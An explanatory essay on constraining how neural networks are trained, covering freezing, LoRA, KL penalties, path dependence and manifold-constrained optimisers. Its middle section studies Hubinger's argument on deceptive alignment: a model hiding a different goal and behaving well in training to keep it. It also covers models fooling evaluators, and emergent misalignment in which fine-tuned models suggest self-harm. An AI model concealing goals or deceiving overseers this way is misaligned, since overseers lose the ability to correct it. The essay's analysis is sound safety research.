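# Constraining how a neural network is trained instead of specifying what it should optimise

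## Objectives, training paths and four kinds of constraint

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, mostly works through the training objective, which is the number that training tries to lower or raise. A developer writes down a measure of good behaviour, and an algorithm searches for any setting of the network's numbers that scores well on it. A path constraint restricts this search and can leave the objective unchanged. It limits the settings that training may pass through, the changes it may make in one step, the total distance it may cover, or the information that may cause a change.

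### What happens in a training run

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network as layers of connected processing nodes and a weight as the strength of one connection. A loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving every weight a little way against its entry:

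new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

In symbols this is w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. This rule is gradient descent, the simplest optimiser (any rule that turns gradients into updates). Adam, a common choice for language models, also rescales each entry of the gradient according to the recent history of that weight's gradients. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes many such rules as w − ηP∇L, where the matrix P rescales the gradient, or leaves it unchanged in the case of plain gradient descent.

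Repeating the update produces a sequence of weight settings called the training path, or trajectory. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point on the path. The US telecommunications agency NTIA counts the weights of intermediate checkpoints as model weights, alongside those of pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training fits the network to a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues on a smaller, more specific set of examples; in full fine-tuning, every weight may change. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more probable, so no correct answers are needed for the model to copy. Because the objective is to raise the reward, the weights move with the gradient instead of against it.

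### Two weights and one training example

A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show what a path constraint can do. For an input u = (u1, u2), it outputs f(u) = x·u1 + y·u2. The only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 1. The output on that input is x + y, so a suitable loss is ½(x + y − 1)², and both entries of its gradient equal x + y − 1.

Gradient descent starts at x = y = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The gradient there is (−1, −1), so the first update moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1). The gradient is then (−0.8, −0.8), and the second update moves them to (0.18, 0.18). Every update removes a fifth of the remaining error and keeps x and y equal, so the weights move along the diagonal and converge to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero.

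Suppose only x may change, so the second entry of each gradient becomes zero before the update. The weights move to (0.1, 0), then (0.19, 0), then (0.271, 0), and end at (1, 0), where the loss is also zero.

The two trained models differ on the input (1, −1), which was not in the training data. The output for this input is x − y, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Both models have zero training loss, so the ban on changing y, not the loss, determined which one training produced.

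Every point on the line x + y = 1 has zero loss, and unconstrained gradient descent ends at the one nearest its start. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that this holds for linear models with a squared loss, whatever the step size, provided that training reaches zero loss. In the example, each gradient is a multiple of the training input (1, 1), so the path stays on the diagonal, which crosses the zero-loss line at (0.5, 0.5), 0.71 from the start. The result also holds when the weights must satisfy a set of linear equations, provided that some zero-loss point satisfies them. Training then ends at the nearest such point. If y must equal 0, the only such point is (1, 0), at distance 1.

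Other changes to the procedure have the same kind of effect without prohibiting anything. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that coordinate descent, an optimiser that changes one weight at a time, may reach a different solution from gradient descent on the same problem. Zhao works through a two-weight case with the condition x + 2y = 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4). If each weight is instead written as the square of another number, and training adjusts those numbers from tiny positive values, the weights end close to (0, 0.5). Such preferences are called implicit regularisation, because they come from the algorithm, the starting point and the way the weights are written rather than from a term in the loss. These are proofs about linear models, so experiments are needed to find out how much the route matters in a large network.

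### Region, step, budget and signal constraints

A region constraint requires the weights to stay inside a given set C at every step. The usual way to enforce it is projection, which replaces a point by the nearest one that the constraint allows. Training makes an ordinary update and then projects:

new weights = nearest point in C to (old weights − step size × gradient)

If C is the set of weight vectors of length 1, for example, the projection divides the updated vector by its length.

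A step constraint is a rule about the direction of a single update or about which weights it may change. Freezing y was an example. Many developers freeze whole layers of a network and train the rest, which is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by a mask of ones and zeros. To forbid a direction v of length 1, one subtracts the component along v from the gradient g, so the update uses g − (v·g)v. In the two-weight example, the gradient has no component along (1, −1), so forbidding that direction doesn't change the path, but forbidding (1, 1) stops training at the first step.

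A budget constraint limits how far training may move in total. The limit can apply to distance in weight space, ‖w − w₀‖ ≤ B, where w₀ is the starting point, to change in the model's outputs, or to the number of steps. With B = 0.5, the example's free path has to stop at about (0.35, 0.35), where the model outputs 0.71 on its training input instead of 1.

Signal constraints limit which data or information can influence an update. If ∇Lᵢ is the gradient from example i, the update uses the sum of mᵢ∇Lᵢ, where mᵢ is 1 for an admitted example and 0 for an excluded one. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a finer version that gives each example its own mask over the parts of the network, so that chosen data can change only a chosen region. In reinforcement learning, a signal constraint can limit the information used to compute the reward. Several developers try to keep the model's chain of thought,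 the reasoning text it writes before its answer, out of the reward calculation, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning may teach the model to write misleading reasoning.

The four kinds overlap. For example, freezing y at 0 is a step constraint, but it also confines the weights to a region, the line y = 0.

A separate distinction is between hard and soft constraints. Training cannot violate a hard constraint, by construction: a frozen weight receives no update. A soft constraint only makes violation costly, usually through a penalty, a term added to the objective that grows as a limit is approached or exceeded. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, use one of the form λ‖w − w₀‖², which rises with the squared distance from the starting weights. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving. Adding (λ/2)(x² + y²) to the loss of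 the two-weight example makes training end at x = y = 1/(2 + λ). For λ = 1 both weights stop at 0.33, and for λ = 0.01 they reach 0.498, almost the unpenalised solution. No value of λ states a maximum distance in advance; how far the weights travel depends also on how strongly the data pull. (Under suitable conditions a penalty and a fixed limit lead to the same solution, but finding the λ that matches a given limit takes extra work.)

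Ordinary gradient descent already contains a soft constraint of this sort. Zhao shows that each update minimises the linear approximation of the loss at the current point plus the squared distance moved divided by 2η, where η is the step size. A smaller step size therefore penalises movement more heavily.

### When a constraint makes no difference

If the two-weight model is also trained on a second example, the input (1, −1) with target 1, then x + y and x − y must both equal 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both conditions. Training from (0, 0) ends there whether or not y is frozen. The first example pushes y up and the second pushes it down by the same amount at every step, so y stays at 0 even when it is free to move. Freezing y changed the model's behaviour when there was only one example, but with both examples it changes neither the final weights nor the path to them.

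Freezing x instead changes the result by making the data impossible to fit. The two pushes on y still cancel at the start, so the permitted part of the gradient is zero and the weights never move.

A path constraint can therefore affect the final model only if several solutions fit the data or the constraint stops training short of the solution it would otherwise reach. In the one-example problem, a budget of 0.5 stops training short, while a budget of 0.8 has no effect because the free path needs only 0.71. In large networks, many different weight settings usually reach the same training loss. Which one training reaches may not make a useful difference, though, because two networks with different weights can still behave alike on every input anyone cares about.

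### KL divergence, LoRA and emergent misalignment

KL divergence measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's. For probabilities p and q over the same possible outputs, it is the sum of p·ln(p/q), measured in nats. If a model gave two answers a probability of 0.5 each before training and gives them 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards, the divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters. In fine-tuning, the old model is usually a frozen copy from before the run, called the reference model. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) adds λ times this divergence, computed on the fine-tuning data, to the loss. Such a penalty measures drift in behaviour on those inputs but can miss drift on others.

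LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by leaving its original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r caps the number of independent directions in which the addition can act. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, which holds about 151 million weights, a LoRA of rank 2 trains 49,152. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to save memory, not to make models safer, but it is still a hard constraint because W₀ receives no updates and the rank of the addition can never exceed r.

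Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. Kaczér and colleagues recount that the resulting models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by suggesting self-harm or voicing racist and sexist views. Drake and Eberstadt put the original rates of such misbehaviour at roughly 20% of responses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. As in the two-weight example, the training data do not settle how the model should behave elsewhere, so models that write equally insecure code can answer everyday questions differently.

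Drake and Eberstadt found such a difference when they changed the method of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on the same insecure code from the same starting weights with each method. Of its responses to unrelated questions, 3.4% were misaligned after low-rank LoRA, the tighter constraint, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The two methods also used different learning rates, and the study covers one model family and in places uses a single random seed, so the gap may be a different size in other settings. A milder change to the training path had no clear effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) fine-tuned an instruction-following version of the same model on risky financial advice and varied only the schedule of step sizes. They found no schedule that gave meaningfully better behaviour on other subjects at a similar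 or lower training loss.

### Three questions about any path constraint

LoRA's constraint can be imposed because the form of the addition enforces it. A rule such as "stay among the weights that produce honest answers" cannot be imposed directly, since nobody can write down that set for a network with billions of weights. Workable constraints therefore use a substitute, such as a distance, a list of directions or a choice of layers.

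A constraint on training may not produce the behaviour the developer wants. Freezing y made the small model output 1 on the input (1, −1), which is an improvement only if the developer wanted 1. In large networks it is much harder to see how a rule about weights affects behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments in which a rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers was enough to produce emergent misalignment, so even a severe limit on the permitted changes can still allow harmful ones.

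It is hard to tell from a model's finished weights whether its training followed the rules, and developers can break their own rules without knowing it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while it was training its model Claude Mythos. The error also affected two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

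## Whether the route of training changes what is learned

In the two-weight model, whether freezing y mattered depended on how much the data left undetermined. The same question arises for large networks. Path dependence is how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training, including how its weights moved. It matters mainly for inputs unlike the training data, since two well-trained networks usually agree on the data they both learned from.

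If path dependence is high, a small change early in training can alter how the final model generalises to unfamiliar inputs. Tests on a half-trained model then give some information about the finished one, and an early correction is likely to last. Path constraints would be powerful but sensitive to the details of training, so a second laboratory with a slightly different setup might get a different result from the same constraint.

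If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution, whatever happened at the start. Findings then transfer more easily between laboratories, but early interventions are weak because later training can undo the structures they created. A constraint would have to keep the network from reaching the unwanted solution until training ends. Real cases may fall between low and high path dependence, and the degree can differ between pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

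### Evidence from repeated runs

The classic evidence for high path dependence comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They also tested the copies on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

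The training data contained little that would penalise a model for ignoring word order, so several rules fitted the data about equally well and the seed influenced which one each copy learned. Reinforcement learning is also erratic, and the same set-up may learn a task in one run and almost nothing in the next. It has a built-in source of path dependence, because the model's own actions determine which data it sees. Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) compares this with a person who likes sweets and swears off dentists, and so never has the experiences at the dentist's that might change the habit.

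Other results suggest that path dependence is low. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, cites an example of grokking. A small network trains on an arithmetic task for a long time without finding the general rule, then converges on exactly the right algorithm. What happens in the long first phase seems not to matter. A footnote adds that grokking did not occur in this experiment without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A soft constraint applied at every step may therefore determine what the network learns, even if the path it takes early in training has no effect.

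Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared networks trained to fit the data by gradient descent with networks found by repeatedly drawing random weights from the distribution used at the start of training and keeping only those that fit. The two methods produced particular solutions with fairly similar probabilities. This suggests that gradient descent adds little to the bias towards certain solutions already present in the network's architecture and starting distribution.

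More recent work on language models suggests that pre-training has low path dependence. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds for each size. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the data. Training was similar across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. However, these models are small, and the study measured language skills, which the data determine fairly tightly, rather than goals or honesty.

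The fine-tuning experiments of 2026 gave mixed results. Drake and Eberstadt found that the choice of method made a difference, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect from the step-size schedule. Together, the results suggest that the route matters most where several rules fit the data, as they do for much of the behaviour that concerns alignment. They don't establish low path dependence for any large model, since that would require runs to agree on practically every input that matters. A single pair of diverging runs is enough to refute it.

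### Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model has a goal other than the intended one, and behaves well during training because this helps it keep that goal. During training it behaves the same way as a model with the intended goal. Which of the two models emerges therefore depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendencies to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger thought low path dependence slightly more likely than high, but analysed both cases. In both, he assumed that training is so demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want in order to succeed.

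He compared three kinds of model that meet this condition. An internally aligned model has the intended goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal but does what the developers want for the time being.

If path dependence is high, the kind of model that training produces depends on how many changes lead to each kind and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, which are goals that correlate with the intended one. In one experiment, an agent trained to fetch a coin at the right-hand edge of a game level learned to go right. Internal alignment requires training to refine such proxies until they match the intended goal, before the model learns that it is in training. Hubinger thought this order unlikely because each further refinement of a proxy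 improves performance by less, and better knowledge of the world also improves performance.

Corrigible alignment replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the developers want. This pointer is hard to get right. A duckling, for example, identifies its mother as the first thing it sees, which fails if it sees a human first. Deception, he argued, requires only the simple change of extending an existing proxy into the distant future. A model whose goal is to collect coins for ever, and which understands training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards now. Everything it learns about the developers' wishes immediately improves its performance. Once the model is deceptive, any long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour, so the gradient no longer corrects the goal.

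If path dependence is low, which algorithm training produces depends only on the properties of the finished algorithm. Hubinger supposed that all three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, and that they differ in how much information it takes to specify the goal. An internally aligned model needs a full description of the intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned model needs a correct pointer to it. A deceptive model can use the simplest long-term goal available, however complicated the intended goal is, so a bias towards simplicity favours deception.

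A bias towards fast computation works against deception, because a deceptive model must repeatedly compute why obedience serves its own goal. Hubinger didn't expect developers to rely on such a bias. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks able to fit the training data perfectly performed worst on new data.

He concluded that deception is the default in both cases and that further behavioural tests won't remove it, because all three kinds of model pass them. Retraining a model after catching it in a deception might only make it more careful about when to defect. Something in the training process has to distinguish between models that behave alike. How strong that something has to be depends on the size of the bias against the aligned model, which he expressed in bits, each a factor of two. A bias of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, which he thought manageable, perhaps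 by training several models and combining them. At 10,000 bits, developers would have to redesign training fundamentally. He guessed that checking a model's chain of thought would offset about two bits.

If path dependence is high, one remedy is to inspect the model's proxies early in training and correct them before the model becomes deceptive and can hide them. Hubinger also allowed that a purely behavioural loss could work if it happened to come with the right biases, so his conclusion is not absolute.

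### Objections to the argument

One reply to the talk disputes that extending a goal into the future is a small change, because the model needs a concept of the long term and the ability to plan over it. Some proxies, such as "start wrapping up to present the result", also make no sense outside a single task. Aligned goals need less long-term planning ability, so training might reach them earlier.

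According to the same reply, training improves the model's knowledge of the intended goal mostly because that knowledge leads to better actions. The model's goals and knowledge would then improve together. Deception is supposed to close a gap between what the model knows about the intended goal and what it acts on, but in this case no large gap would open.

The simplicity argument has a similar weakness. To imitate an aligned model, a deceptive one must represent the intended goal somewhere in its knowledge of the world. An aligned model could use that same representation as its own goal by adding only a short reference to it, so the two models would be nearly equal in complexity. This seems a serious problem for Hubinger's version, which counts the full description of the goal as added complexity for the internally aligned model while assuming that both models have identical knowledge of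 the world.

Another commenter argued that training data can explain much of what Hubinger attributed to inductive bias. Image classifiers often rely on texture, which the commenter blamed on training with small random crops that don't contain whole shapes. With larger crops, the networks learn shapes. Hubinger replied that data and bias always determine the result together. When asked for numbers, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by deceptive alignment at roughly 60%. One respondent, who estimated the total risk from misalignment this century at about 20%, found Hubinger's figure implausible. They could not settle the disagreement by measurement because nobody could count the bits in a real network.

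### Turner's view of reward

Hubinger's argument treats the objective as something that a model may or may not come to share. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts instead from what reward does to the weights. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the update is:

new weights = old weights + step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action

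Suppose a single weight z sets the probability of the first of two actions to 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0, both actions have probability 0.5. If the model takes the first action, receives a reward of 1 and the step size is 0.1, z rises to 0.05 and the probability to about 0.512. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to about 0.525. The reward only scales the change in z. It isn't an input to the model, and nothing in this calculation makes the model represent or seek it.

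Turner's example is an agent that receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The training update strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the agent later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a computation aimed at it. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward, so we can't tell from selection alone which of these the model will pursue.

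In 2023 Turner restricted the claim that reward is not the optimization target to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Part of the dispute is about words. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the success metric that guides its learning. Both kinds of goal apply while an agent is learning, but only the first applies after training stops.

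In a later essay, Turner argues against the common plan of finding an objective that captures what people want even under extreme optimisation, then training a model to care only about that objective. He points out that nobody has found such an objective even for copying a strawberry and then doing nothing else. A model that cared about the evaluator's score would also have a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and Turner was 95% confident that such plans exist for any realistic objective.

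He also considers the plan unnecessary, because a training signal need not resemble the goal it produces. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs rewards it first for lifting its front paws, without valuing lifted paws for their own sake. On this view, training signals matter most early and midway through training, while the model's values can still change. This assumes path dependence, because timing would make no difference if all routes led to the same values.

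The update rule still contains a reward, and somebody has to decide which actions earn it. In an appendix, Turner gives Hubinger's answer in a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a fair account of his view. In the example, an overseer watches an agent through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching gold coins. The agent could fool the overseer with a fake video, but this does no harm if the agent has learned to want gold coins. Hubinger agreed in principle, but he expected that in practice the overseer would need further rewards to rule out an interest in silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

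Daniel Ziegler, another researcher whom Turner consulted, wanted people to be able to grade every training situation that the AI can understand. Turner thought this was too demanding late in training, but he agreed that choosing rewards and tasks was the central unsolved problem. The reply therefore shows that training needs some standard, but it leaves open Turner's narrower claim that the standard can be imperfect if it strengthens the right computations at the right time. A path constraint also needs a standard, because it can exclude some updates but doesn't determine which of the rest are good.

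### An optimiser that stays near its starting point

Another argument is that gradient descent is greedy, meaning each update has to improve performance immediately. Early in training, a network may represent only crude correlates of the intended goal, so the updates tie its behaviour to those. When a better representation appears later, the crude rules already work well and little gradient remains to replace them. A less greedy procedure would have the network learn about the world first and tie its behaviour to the goal afterwards.

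One proposed remedy, tentatively named stochastic cone descent, restricts each step to the cone of directions within an angle α of steepest descent. From this cone, the optimiser takes the direction d with the smallest scalar product d·(w − w₀), where w is the current weight vector and w₀ is the starting point, so it moves away from the start as little as the cone allows. With α = 0 this is gradient descent. The cone rule leaves every zero-loss point where it is and only changes which one training reaches, whereas a penalty on distance from the start shifts the solution.

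In the two-weight example, the rule has no benefit. Small steps zigzag around the diagonal and end close to (0.5, 0.5), the nearest solution, which gradient descent also reaches. The rule could help only in networks where steepest descent takes an indirect path.

A critic compared the idea to momentum or Adam, which alter the steps of gradient descent but leave its basic dynamics unchanged. Its proposer replied correctly that neither method uses the distance from the starting point, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the optimiser is greedy. For any α below 90 degrees, a sufficiently small step still lowers the loss immediately, so training can't include a phase of learning about the world that brings no immediate gain. The proposer reported no experiment. Preferring nearby solutions could even do harm if Hubinger is right that a model with an early proxy goal needs few changes to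 its goals to become deceptive, although few changes to goals need not mean a short distance in weight space.

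## Keeping the weights on a fixed geometric surface

Training under the cone rule can still reach every weight setting, whereas a hard region constraint excludes most of them. Researchers have recently enforced such constraints in language models with billions of weights, using regions defined by a short formula. They wanted faster and steadier training rather than safety, but their experiments show the drawbacks and benefits of enforcing a constraint exactly.

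### One step on a circle

Projected gradient descent follows each gradient update with a projection back onto the permitted set. In the two-weight model with loss ½(x + y − 1)², the permitted set is a circle if the vector (x, y) must have length 1. At (0.6, 0.8) the gradient is (0.4, 0.4). With a step size of 0.5, the update gives (0.4, 0.6), which has zero loss but a length of about 0.72. Dividing by that length gives the nearest point on the circle, about (0.555, 0.832).

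Most of this step pointed into the circle, and the projection cancelled that part. The manifold version removes it before taking the step. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, and its tangent space at a point is the set of directions that run along the surface there. On the circle, these are the directions at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient's component along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.56, and subtracting 0.56 × (0.6, 0.8) from the gradient leaves (0.064, −0.048). The update then moves the weights to (0.568, 0.824), which has length 1.0008. A small correction called a retraction returns the point to the surface. Here, that means dividing by the length, which gives (0.568, 0.823).

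The subtraction uses the same arithmetic as removing a forbidden direction from an update, except that the direction changes as the weights move. A tangent step of length 0.04 increases the squared length of the weights from 1 to 1 + 0.04² = 1.0016. This error grows with the square of the step length, so halving the step cuts it to a quarter. An approximate retraction that takes little compute is therefore usually good enough.

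If training continues, both versions approach (0, 1), where the loss is zero. They would approach (1, 0) instead if they started from (0.8, 0.6). The constraint has reduced a line of solutions to two points, and the starting point determines which one training approaches.

### The surfaces in use

In a language model, the constraint applies separately to each weight matrix. A layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix W, and each row of W produces one output. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 triples the vector (1, 0) and halves (0, 1). *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the first three surfaces below.

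| Surface | Rule | Return to the surface | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius sphere | The root of the summed squares of all entries equals R | Rescale the whole matrix | Growth or shrinkage of the matrix as a whole |
| Fixed row norms | Every row has length R | Rescale each row | A few outputs dominating through long rows |
| Spectral sphere | The largest singular value equals R | Rescale the whole matrix | Stretching of any input by more than R |
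| Orthogonal matrices | Rows have length 1 and are perpendicular | Set every singular value to 1 | Overlap between rows, and any stretching |

Fixing the length of each row of a weight matrix does not fix how much the matrix stretches its inputs. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, but because they are not perpendicular, the matrix they form stretches some inputs by a factor of 1.26. Requiring the matrix to be orthogonal prevents this but greatly restricts the matrix, because a square orthogonal matrix has only about half the degrees of freedom of an unrestricted one.

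Rescaling does not give the nearest point on the spectral sphere. For R = 1, the nearest permitted matrix to the diagonal one above has entries 1 and 0.5, whereas rescaling gives 1 and 0.17. An and colleagues use rescaling because finding the nearest point exactly requires a full decomposition of the matrix. They also note that the surface is not strictly a manifold, since it has no unique tangent space where the two largest singular values are equal. Under random updates, the probability that they are exactly equal is zero.

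*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (Yoshihara, 2026) trains GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and shows what can happen when nothing limits the singular values. The model uses attention, which scores how relevant each token (a word or word fragment) is to the others and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For fixed inputs, the largest possible scores grow with the product of the spectral norms (largest singular values) of two matrices, the query and key projections. If one of T tokens leads the rest by a score of Δ, the others together receive a share of at most (T − 1)e^(−Δ). With 1,024 tokens and a lead of 20, that is about two millionths, and almost no gradient passes through the attention shares.

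Yoshihara compared orthogonal matrices with a looser rule that keeps the columns perpendicular but lets their lengths vary. Both runs that used the looser rule in attention became unstable as the largest singular values exploded. The best run used orthogonal matrices in attention and the looser rule in the other main layers. It reached a validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) of 3.354, against 3.368 with orthogonal matrices throughout and 3.386 without constraints. All runs used the same random seed and optimiser settings. The looser rule was used without weight decay, so a soft penalty might also have prevented the instability.

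### Muon, Manifold Muon and the spectral sphere

The Muon optimiser averages recent gradients into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, then sets all its nonzero singular values to 1 and uses the result, msign(M) = UVᵀ, as the update. If M has singular values 3 and 0.5, the update is equally strong in both directions. Among all updates with spectral norm 1, msign(M) has the largest scalar product with M, so it should reduce the loss fastest. A few rounds of matrix multiplication give a close approximation of msign(M). Muon limits the updates but not the weights, which can still grow over many steps.

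Manifold Muon keeps the weights orthogonal as well. It looks for the update that promises the fastest fall in the loss among those with spectral norm 1 that are tangent to the surface. For a square orthogonal matrix Q with gradient G, the answer is:

Φ = Q · msign(½(QᵀG − GᵀQ))

The optimiser subtracts Φ times the step size from the weight matrix, then retracts the result to an orthogonal matrix. The calculation is harder for rectangular matrices, and Yoshihara ran 20 steps of an inner search for each update.

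Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, fix only the largest singular value. Each update has four stages:

1. Repeated multiplication finds the largest singular value σ of W and the corresponding output and input directions, u and v. Starting from the previous step's directions makes this quick.
2. The optimiser multiplies W by R/σ, which returns it to the surface.
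3. It computes Φ = msign(M + λuvᵀ) and adjusts the number λ until Φ has no component along uvᵀ, the direction that would change the largest singular value. This component never falls as λ rises, so the optimiser can find the right λ by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes five to seven rounds on average.
4. It subtracts Φ, multiplied by R and the step size, from W.

The radius R is proportional to the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, which keeps signals at a similar scale in layers of different widths. Xie and colleagues also describe a gentler second stage that moves σ only part of the way towards R, by an amount proportional to the step size. They say in an appendix that they use this gentler stage in place of weight decay, but the main text describes exact rescaling, so it is unclear how strictly their large runs kept σ at R.

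### Measured gains and costs

Xie and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, finished with a validation loss of 2.588. Muon reached that loss in 12% fewer steps and the spectral-sphere method in 19% fewer. But each spectral-sphere step took 11.45% longer than a Muon step, even after extensive engineering. At the measured step times, the spectral-sphere method reaches AdamW's final loss in about 8% less time than AdamW, and Muon in about 10% less. The step size had been tuned for AdamW, so both figures may understate the gains.

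A simpler variant, MuonSphere, rescales the weights and then takes an ordinary Muon step without searching for λ. It added 1.03% to Muon's step time. Its average score on eight benchmark tasks was 56.2%, compared with 56.4% for the full method and 55.3% for Muon. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from rescaling rather than from choosing the ideal tangent direction.

The other two large tests concerned stability. One used a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The spectral-sphere method gave the lowest validation loss and spread the tokens most evenly among the experts. The other test used a network of 200 layers. AdamW's loss spiked repeatedly, while the spectral-sphere method had the lowest and steadiest loss. Xie and colleagues present these losses only as curves.

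An and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. It projects the averaged gradient onto the tangent space, applies msign and retracts the result. With five seeds per setting, it beat Muon on models with 240 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion weights. At the largest size, the Frobenius version lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 12.99 to 12.85, a fall in loss of about 0.011 nats per token, and training took 1.6% longer.

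Most language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. The benefit was larger when An and colleagues removed the standard ones from a model with 330 million weights. Muon then diverged at the highest step size they tried, while both constrained versions remained stable. The best losses were 2.739 on the spectral sphere and 2.813 for Muon.

In another test, the weights were stored in a 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/510 to 1/256 of a weight. Muon's loss rose by 1.15 in the smallest model and 0.94 in the middle one, because the weights grew until many updates were rounded away. With the weights kept on the Frobenius sphere, the increases were about 0.02.

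### Orthogonality beyond norm control

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, tested whether orthogonality helps once row norms are controlled. They divided each matrix into blocks of d rows and required rows to be perpendicular only within a block. With d = 1, each row's direction lies on its own sphere and no row has to be perpendicular to another. Each row's length was learned separately, so raising d changed only the angles between rows.

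The method takes the tangent step using Muon's direction, then retracts with a short polynomial instead of a matrix decomposition. On the circle, the polynomial's first two terms multiply the point by 1 − 0.0016/2 = 0.9992, which already restores its length almost exactly. The version with d = 1 trained 1.6% to 1.8% more slowly than Muon. The table gives validation losses averaged over three seeds.

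| Method | 360 million weights | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| Fixed Frobenius norm | 2.469 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
| Row directions on spheres (d = 1) | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| Perpendicular rows in blocks of 32 | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

The gain of 0.012 to 0.013 from d = 1 is small but consistent. At the smallest size, where doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by 0.062, the gain is equivalent to about 16% more training. Orthogonality in blocks of 32 lost some of this gain, and larger blocks did worse. Manifold Muon had a higher loss than d = 1 at every block size tested, by 0.026 to 0.142 in the smallest model and by 0.023 to 0.063 at 1.3 billion weights. One arrangement, which used flexible factors to let rows mix within blocks of the query and key matrices, did better than d = 1, but its advantage shrank from 0.0046 to 0.0007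 as the models grew.

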